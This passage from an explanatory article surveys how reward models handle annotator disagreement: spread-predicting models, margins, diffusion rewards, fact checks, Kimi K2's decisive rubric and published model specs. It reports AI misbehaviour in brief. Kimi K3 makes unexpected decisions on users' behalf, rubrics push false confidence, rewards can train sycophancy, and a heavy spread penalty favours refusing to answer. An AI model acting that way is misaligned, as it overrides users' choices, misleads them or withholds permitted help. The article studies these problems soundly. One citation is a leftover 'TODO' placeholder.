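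| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the new model detected splits much better than the Bradley-Terry model and was equally accurate. It still ranked a divided pair below an undivided one 38.5% of the time, partly because panels of four are noisy. With about 500 test pairs, each AUROC is uncertain by roughly ±0.05, which is too much to tell which of the two mean-and-variance models detects splits better on HelpSteer2. Some of the improvement over Bradley-Terry may come from no longer misclassifying ties as splits.

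The classifier predicts what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. These predictions can peak at both 1 and 5 when people either love or hate a response, whereas a bell curve has a single peak and would wrongly put the most common opinion in the middle. The classifier measures divisiveness by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s, which gives 0.25 if annotators split evenly between the extremes and zero if they all choose 3. This measure doesn't capture milder splits, such as one between 2s and 4s.

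The earlier model, which follows the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, learns only from which response won, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences. Fang and colleagues prove that such data can't determine the spread, because multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. In the first pair above, doubling them all would still give A a 92% chance of the higher reward, but it would cut the predicted share of ties from 22% to 11%. Data with ties can therefore rule out the doubled values.

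This ambiguity doesn't explain why the earlier model was so inaccurate, since rescaling never changes which response has the higher mean. In Fang and colleagues' own tests, a similar model was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry. The earlier model's near-chance accuracy on MultiPref may therefore be due to how it was trained.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response with an 84% chance of exceeding −1 and a 16% chance of exceeding 1 has a mean quality of 0 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

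When one of DeepSeek's models supplied these labels for MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. On a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley-Terry. The extra labels apparently helped more with recognising faulty answers than with predicting what people like. They came from a judge or another reward model, with one verdict per response, so they contain no human disagreement. A large spread could partly mean that the judge's verdict was hard to predict.

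### Scaling the margin by disagreement

A simpler method keeps the single score but changes how far apart two responses' scores need to be. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, describes subtracting a margin from the gap between the scores before calculating the penalty. The margin is larger when the annotator states a stronger preference, so the reward model has to score the two responses further apart to get the same penalty.

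Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, base the margin on agreement among many judgments instead. Because collecting more human votes is expensive, they asked Llama-3 70B to compare each pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. The margin is

> m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

so a unanimous vote gives 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and an even split gives zero.

This method widens the reward gap more on pairs where people agree than on pairs where they are divided. If the human labels split in the same proportions as the synthetic votes, the best-fitting gap rises from 0.405 to about 0.45 for a 60/40 split, and from 2.94 to about 3.80 for a 95/5 split. The difference between the two gaps grows, but both now overstate the agreement.

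For the test, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with a single correct answer, it stayed at about 0.80. This is the hoped-for pattern, but the sample is small. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic votes may also misrepresent how people's preferences divide, and they didn't train a language model with the new rewards.

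Margins have had mixed results elsewhere. *Llama 2* reports that a margin improved accuracy on clearly different responses, but also made scores more extreme and split them into two groups, a drawback if the scores are meant to represent moderate disagreement. Meta dropped the margin from its next models because the benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert notes that most reward models have no margin term, though methods that train a language model directly on preferences use margins heavily.

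*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these methods. A labeller sees two comparisons and marks which preference is stronger, and the reward gap in the weaker comparison becomes the margin for the stronger one. Giving every preference equal representation produced the most accurate model, about 8 percentage points ahead of the nearest alternative, but a version trained on strong preferences more often wrote better responses. In the main test, the strengths came from LLM evaluators' scores, so the margin records how much better one response seemed rather than how many people would disagree.

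### Rewards that represent several opinions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small group. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A above B. The researchers add one model at a time, training each to correct the group's remaining error.

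On four datasets, groups of two to four reward models matched annotators' splits more closely than any single reward model could. But Halpern and colleagues treated a single model as predicting that 100% of annotators would prefer the response it scored higher. A Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability, so it could match a 60/40 split exactly by predicting 60%. They didn't compare the groups with such a model. They also note that many different sets of opinions could produce the same votes, so the individual reward models may not correspond to real groups of people.

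Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use one model to represent several opinions of a response. They use diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. A language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then turns random noise into a score in ten steps, guided by those numbers. Repeating this from 32 different random starts gives 32 scores, which can cluster around several values.

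The researchers trained one version on ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, and another on preferred and rejected responses. The table compares both versions with ArmoRM, which used the same attribute data; FsfairX, which supplied the language model; and a newer Skywork model. All scores are out of 100.

| Reward model | Human preference (PPE) | Correctness (PPE) | Correctness (JudgeBench) |
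|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 60.6 | 61.4 | 53.2 |
| FsfairX | 63.1 | 61.1 | 56.6 |
| Diffusion, attribute ratings | 62.5 | 63.8 | 58.6 |
| Diffusion, preference pairs | 63.0 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |

Neither diffusion model predicted human preferences better than FsfairX, though both did somewhat better on correctness. Skywork V2, which gives each response a single score, was far ahead on everything, so a reward model doesn't need to represent several opinions to choose the better response.

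The better test is whether the diffusion scores spread out where people disagree. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with repeated human helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2. The scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were at most one point apart, and for 55.5% of responses whose ratings were at least two points apart.

Clustered scores are a real but weak signal of disagreement. About 43% of all responses had ratings at least two points apart, compared with about 53% of those with clustered scores, by the same calculation. Used to detect such disagreement, clustering would have an AUROC of about 0.59. That is close to the mean-and-variance model's 0.582 on HelpSteer2, though that test used pairs rather than single responses.

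The predicted distributions also matched human helpfulness ratings better than a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. But for correctness ratings, the baseline did better on two of three measures.

### What training can do with the estimate

The simplest way to use recorded disagreement is to drop divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing them or handling them specially, but they tried removal only for a benchmark. They used their classifier to rank WildBench's prompts and read the 50 most divisive. Of these, 21 raised the question of whether the model should comply or refuse, and eight were ambiguous. In one of the top three, the user asked for the value of an integral in a linked picture. The integral has a correct answer, and the responses differed in whether the model claimed to see the picture. Training that treated such prompts as matters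 of taste would teach the model false balance.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models using several ways of handling disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models with DPO. An LLM judge scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

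| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Dropping disputed responses did worst, but it also left much less data, since people disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses. Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer because each gives at most one label per response. Averaging did better, which suggests that the minority ratings contained useful information. Ali and colleagues didn't measure hedging, so the experiment shows only that handling disagreement differently can change a trained model.

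Dropping contested questions could also make false confidence worse. In the earlier toy dataset, it would lower the single weight for hedging from −0.49 to −0.85, because the examples that favoured hedging would be gone.

Giving divisive pairs less weight is a milder version of the same remedy, but it doesn't by itself narrow their reward gaps. Halving the weight of every vote on a 60/40 pair halves the push in both directions, so a sufficiently flexible reward model still learns a reward gap of 0.405. The change only reduces the pair's influence on what the model learns about other pairs. *TODO* (2024) found that adding pairs labelled as ties slows the growth of reward gaps, but labelling a split as a tie again confuses disagreement with indifference.

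Developers can also subtract a multiple of the spread from the reward. In the earlier Borda example, the three necklace answers were a flat "Gold is better", a short guide and a refusal. Their average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and their spreads are 4.9, 0.6 and 0. If the reward is the average minus 0.4 times the spread, the flat answer still scores highest. At 1 times the spread, the guide does, and at 1.5 times, the refusal does. The penalty can therefore discourage false confidence, but if it is too strong, it favors refusing to answer.

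Fang and colleagues found that penalising the spread helped select the best of several responses, as judged by a larger reward model. They also used their rewards to train a small Llama model. Its scores from the larger model stayed high, while those of models trained with majority labels or the plain mean-and-variance reward soon declined. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with diffusion rewards, and it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while a model trained with FsfairX scored 73.6. By default, their method averages the sampled scores into one number, which discards the disagreement. Neither study measured how the trained models worded answers to contested questions.

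The most direct approach is to reward answers that describe the disagreement. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, without estimating a spread. They started from a dataset of social situations, each with several machine-written points of view that people had reviewed. A model received more reward for covering more of these views without repeating itself.

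This experiment did measure the text of the trained model's answers, using an automatic score for how well they covered the reference views. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.6 before training, 27.2 when told to give several perspectives, and 46.7 after training without being told. Rewards can therefore teach even a small model to present several sides unprompted.

But the training data included only situations that call for several perspectives. Fu and colleagues had language models add perspectives until every situation had at least five, and they tested the result on situations of the same kind. A model trained this way might also list five perspectives on a factual question, such as what the capital of Mauritania is. The reward also counts every view equally, so a model can't learn from it whether opinion is split 50/50 or 95/5. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization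 Properties* (2026) addresses that gap more directly by training models on the measured distribution of people's values for each question. It notes that few others have tried to match such a distribution.

### When the disagreement is a missed error

All these methods can treat a factual error as a difference of taste. Suppose five annotators rate a response from 0 to 4. Four give it a 4, but the fifth notices a false claim and gives it a 0. A poem that four people love and one hates would get the same ratings, so a reward model that learned only the spread of ratings would treat the two responses alike.

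Each case needs a different treatment. Dropping the factual response discards the one correct objection. Rewarding the model for mentioning disagreement would teach it to present the false claim as a matter of opinion. Subtracting the spread of ratings from the reward works better for the false claim, whose reward it lowers, but it also penalises the poem for being unusual.

Errors played a part in roughly a seventh to a quarter of the diverging preferences that Zhang and colleagues examined. Those disagreements could be about taste only where some annotators noticed the error but minded it less than others did.

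The spread that a reward model predicts can also come from the model's own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues had their model choose the best of several answers to questions with known solutions, then excluded the 30% of choices where its sampled scores overlapped most. Accuracy was 50.8% on all the maths problems and 57.0% on those that remained. The overlap helped identify likely mistakes on problems whose answers don't depend on taste.

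Developers could test whether annotators disagree because some missed an error or because their tastes differ by showing them the alleged error and asking them to rate the response again. Disagreement caused by a missed error should shrink, while disagreement over taste should remain. Separate correctness ratings take less work to collect but don't remove the ambiguity. In HelpSteer2, annotators' ratings differed by at least two points for 42.0% of responses on correctness and 43.5% on helpfulness. Some of the correctness disagreements may be about completeness, which that scale also covers.

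## Separate scoring for correctness and taste, and written rules

A reward model that predicts a spread of opinion still doesn't show why annotators disagree. Other researchers first classify the prompt as calling for a judgment of correctness or of taste, then score the responses by a method suited to that judgment.

### Adding fact checks to a preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, keep an ordinary reward model and add separate checks to its score:

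> reward = λ × preference score + sum of (w × check result), over the checks that apply to the prompt

The weights λ and w are all set to 1. A language model called the router reads the prompt and decides which checks apply. The fact check finds the claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence from a search engine or a language model's own knowledge, and gives each response a score of 0 or 1. The instruction check covers requirements that a program can test, such as a length limit. A language model writes the test programs, and the score is the share of requirements that the response meets.

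Peng and colleagues tested the system on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs set a correct response against an incorrect one in a more appealing style. ArmoRM, the reward model they started from, chose the correct response in only 34.6% of the hard pairs, worse than guessing. Style evidently affected its scores more than correctness did. Adding the checks, run by GPT-4o mini, raised accuracy on these pairs to 60.2%. The average over three benchmarks rose from 56.5% to 72.5%. Using a search engine didn't help, perhaps because it returned irrelevant material.

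They also trained a small language model, Zephyr-7B, with each kind of score. The model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a training pair.

| Zephyr-7B | TriviaQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (popular falsehoods) | MT-Bench (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 54.8 | 39.5 | 5.2 |
| Trained on the preference score alone | 51.6 | 44.4 | 6.0 |
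| Trained on the preference score and checks | 55.3 | 48.5 | 6.1 |

This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of pooled judgments than comparisons of base and finished models, because both trained copies had the same starting point and prompts. Training on preferences alone made the model slightly worse at trivia. Adding the checks removed that loss without making the model worse at conversation. But the tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether either copy could distinguish contested questions from settled ones.

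The result is also still a single number, and the fact check can add at most one point to it. The early Skywork model scored two Wimbledon champions 18 points apart, and one point would hardly matter beside a gap that large, so the weights have to suit the reward model. On the necklace prompt, a good router would leave the choice of metal to the preference score. The checks would then cover the facts about price and tarnish, but they wouldn't reward the model for mentioning that people disagree about the rest.

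### Different reasoning for different tasks

In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied diverging preferences) trained a reasoning reward model, Mix-GRM, to evaluate responses in two ways.

For preference tasks, the model reasons broadly. Its training examples combine several independent evaluations of the same pair of responses to cover many criteria, such as tone, clarity and creativity. For correctness tasks, it reasons in depth by first solving the problem itself, then using that solution to judge the responses on a few criteria. After learning from 9,000 examples, the model trained on another 21,000 with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for choosing the response that human labellers preferred.

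The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Style of evaluation | Preference, before RL | Correctness, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| In-depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Matched to the task | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Matching the evaluation style to the task worked best throughout. Before reinforcement learning, using the wrong style lowered scores by about 3 points on both kinds of task. Afterwards, broad evaluation scored 6.2 points lower than in-depth evaluation on correctness tasks, but in-depth evaluation did no worse than broad evaluation on preference tasks. So the paper's claim that depth improves judgments of correctness but worsens judgments of preference holds only for the first stage of training.

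That result doesn't show that it is safe to treat tastes as facts. Accuracy here means agreement with a label with only one winner, and the reward is the same whether annotators were unanimous or nearly tied. Much of the chat data came from HelpSteer3, whose developers had already excluded the most divisive pairs. A judge that first answers "gold or silver?" itself might also give a lower score to a response that picks the other metal or declines to choose.

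### Criteria that the user supplies

A reward model can also use criteria supplied by the user. If the user says the recipient wears silver earrings and dislikes polishing jewellery, the reward model can score each response against those facts. Two users can then get different recommendations, and neither recommendation has to be presented as right for everyone. Jia and colleagues propose such customizable reward models, building on their finding that a judge can recognise the case for either of two answers once it is given the reasons.

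The method needs criteria, though, and many users give none. A developer who guesses them can repeat the original error less visibly, since a confident "Gold is better" would then rest on a preference the user never stated. Criteria also shouldn't change what an answer presents as fact. A user may reasonably want a short or gentle answer about vaccines, but a reward model that used "agrees with me" as a criterion would train sycophancy.

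### Kimi K2: separate signals and a decisive rubric

A developer can score correctness and taste separately and still encourage false confidence. The clearest documented case is Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the developers' technical report, describes verifiable rewards for mathematics and logic problems with known solutions and for programming tasks with unit tests. A separate judge checked for factual claims that the material given to the model didn't support. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared pairs of its own responses using a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the results were used as the reward.

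The rubric had three core criteria:

- clarity and relevance, which favours short answers that keep to the question;
- conversational fluency and engagement;
- an objective and grounded tone, without flattery or commentary on the question itself.

Under the first criterion, a response should offer "a single, well-defined answer" when the person expects a choice. The necklace prompt is a request for a choice, so "Gold" meets this criterion better than "It depends on what she wears". The third criterion may add to the pressure for a single answer. It is meant for remarks that a question is odd or oddly structured, but a strict judge could also apply it to the remark that a question has no right answer.

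Two other rules banned opening compliments and explanations of why the response was good. The developers say in their limitations section that the rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". The published list doesn't include this ban, so either the list is incomplete or the judge applied the other rules as if they prohibited hedging and disclaimers.

The developers warned that the rubric may favour confident responses "even in contexts involving ambiguity or subjectivity", and that the model may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty. They suggested that later versions might handle calibrated uncertainty better.

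Their two reasons concern different faults. "I might be wrong" expresses doubt about an answer, and a model can drop that phrase and still report that people disagree. Demanding a single answer is the greater problem for matters of taste, because it penalises reporting the disagreement itself. In the earlier toy example, a reward model trained on two kinds of question together learned one negative weight for hedging. Here the developers wrote a similar penalty into the scoring of open-ended questions, where hedges are most often appropriate.

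The separation was also incomplete. During training, the developers kept updating the model's skill as a judge with results from the verifiable tasks, to ground its "more subjective judgments in verifiable data". This could make the model better at judging reasoning, but it could also carry over a tendency to treat questions as having one right answer, which Ni and colleagues suspected in models trained on mathematics and code.

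This evidence is about what the training rewarded. The developers didn't report how often Kimi K2 hedged or train a second version with a different rubric, so the size of the effect is unknown. The case does show that scoring correctness and taste separately doesn't solve the problem if the taste score rewards decisiveness.

Kimi's developers changed part of this design for later models. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), they kept automatic checks for verifiable tasks and used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, partly to avoid overfitting to a single preference signal. The qualities they name include helpfulness, an appropriate level of detail and the aesthetic quality of the model's output, but not calibrated uncertainty.

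In its launch post for Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation. When a user's intent is ambiguous, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. The company attributes this to training on long, difficult tasks. Stating a taste as a fact is a different behavior, but in both cases the model decides something it could have left to the user.

### What developers tell their models to do

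OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents on how their models should behave, and these address both errors more directly than Kimi K2's rubric did.

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the main rule for contested questions is to take an objective point of view by default. The model should describe the significant views fairly, explain how well supported each one is, and give each attention in proportion to its support, which is meant to prevent false balance. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists a companion rule from an earlier version that models should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, so a user can still get a one-sided essay by asking for one.

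OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the defaults for tone and style can shift with the context of a conversation, but those for truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks, so that the user knows about the change. A sceptical remark about vaccines should therefore affect the model's tone at most. OpenAI also argues that intelligence can replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but not where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

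OpenAI last revised the rules in August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the new version clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to questions such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its own opinion on divisive political ones. This reticence applies mainly to questions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the earth, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it.

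Both companies' examples come mostly from politics, ethics and science, where a wrong answer does the most damage, and less often from everyday tastes. Applied literally, a rule about describing significant views would also cover a choice between gold and silver jewellery, but few people would want a survey of opinion every time they asked about jewellery. A short answer such as "I'd pick gold, but it's a matter of taste" would answer the question without presenting a preference as a fact.

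### Whether models follow the rules

A written rule affects a model only through training or through the instructions it receives, and OpenAI describes its document as partly a target. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the document. They wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 points in the rules. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

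| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models comply with the rules more often than GPT-4o did, and Guo and Wolfe report improvement both overall and in honesty and transparency. Part of the increase comes from testing older models against rules written after their training. The model with the highest score was also the grader. With 596 conversations, sampling error is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the differences among the latest models are weak evidence that any one complies more often than the others.

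These figures are weak evidence about how models handle contested questions in particular. The test has fewer than three conversations per point, and Guo and Wolfe call it a "low-resolution" view. They give no separate rate for contested or settled questions. A model could comply 87% of the time overall and still fail most of the few conversations about disputed claims.

OpenAI treats expressing calibrated uncertainty as a separate problem from following instructions or keeping to safety limits. It notes that these behaviours often require different training techniques.

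### Answers that lay out several views

A model can present all the reasonable views in a single answer instead of choosing one. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. A model that only matches how often people hold each opinion shows each user only one view.

Researchers usually score such an answer by its coverage, the share of reasonable views on a list that the answer expresses, as Fu and colleagues did in their experiment.

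Coverage doesn't account for how much support each view has, or for whether the answer conveys this. Suppose four views on a question have the support of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of informed people. An answer that presents only the two most popular views scores 50%, and so does one that presents only the two least popular. Weighting each view by its support changes these scores to 80% and 20%. Even with weighting, an answer could present all four views, imply that they were equally common, and still score 100%.

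Coverage also doesn't penalise false balance. The list of reasonable views on whether humans are warming the climate has one entry. An answer that gives only that view scores 100%, but so does an answer that adds two refuted alternatives. The score must also measure precision, the share of the presented views that are on the list, to distinguish them. Precision is 100% for the first answer and 33% for the second.

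Both measures depend on the list. If the people or models who compile it include a refuted claim, the reward will train models to present false balance, and if they omit a reasonable minority view, models will learn to ignore it. A long list may also be less useful to a reader who wanted a recommendation. Such an answer would have scored poorly on Kimi K2's rubric for its length alone.

### Deciding which questions are matters of taste

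Every method that scores correctness and taste separately needs someone or something to sort the questions. Agentic Reward Modeling uses a language model to sort them based on the prompt. Mix-GRM sorted its training examples by dataset and then relied on the trained model to recognise the kind of task. For rules like OpenAI's Model Spec, the company decides. Any OpenAI employee can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text after considering public feedback.

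Peng and colleagues measured how much accuracy their system lost through poor routing by comparing their router with an ideal one that always picked the appropriate check. With GPT-4o mini, the ideal router raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on each of the three benchmarks. With the much smaller Llama-3 8B, it raised accuracy by 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge. Poor routing can therefore remove much of the benefit of good checks. But their router chose between checking facts and checking instructions, which is probably easier than recognising a matter of taste.

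Even an accurate sorter can cause many errors if one kind of question is much more common. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 prompts are settled and 200 are contested, and that the sorter classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will label 260 prompts as contested, but 80 of those, or 31%, will be settled. If the developer rewards the model for presenting several views on every prompt labelled contested, those 80 will train false balance. The 20 contested prompts labelled settled will train false confidence, but they make up under 3% of the 740 prompts with that label.

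How cautious the sorter should be depends on the harm from each error. Let p be the probability that a question is contested, B the harm from false balance if it is settled, and C the harm from false confidence if it is contested. Treating the question as contested then has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, and treating it as settled has an expected cost of pC. It is better to treat it as contested when

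> p > B / (B + C)

The threshold for treating a question as contested should depend on the subject. For necklaces, both errors are trivial, and if they are equally bad the threshold is 50%. For a question about vaccine safety, a developer might judge false balance nine times as harmful as the opposite error, and should then treat the question as contested only if it is more than 90% likely to be contested. In the trivia game, overconfidence did more lasting damage than hedging, which supports a lower threshold, though the game tested only questions of fact.

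People also disagree about which questions are matters of fact and which are matters of taste. Expert opinion is the better guide on human-caused warming, but the relevant evidence on whether a joke is offensive is how the community itself is split, as Coyne argues. On political subjects, one side may gain if a chatbot treats a question as open, which gives people a motive to dispute how it is classified. Developers can at least publish how they classify such questions, so that critics can object to specific decisions.

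Dividing questions into correctness and preference also leaves no place for disputed facts. The cause of the Bronze Age collapse isn't a matter of taste, so a router would probably send the question to the fact check, which must score each response 0 or 1 even though the evidence doesn't settle which is right. It would help to add a third category, in which the reward depends on how well an answer reports the state of the evidence, as the IPCC's confidence levels do for climate science.

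Sorting individual claims would avoid some errors that come from sorting whole prompts. "Gold costs more than silver" and "Gold is better" can appear in the same answer, and only the price claim needs evidence. Peng and colleagues' fact check already compares responses claim by claim, so a developer could extend it to label each claim as checkable, disputed or a matter of taste. A wrong label would distort the reward for one sentence instead of the whole answer.
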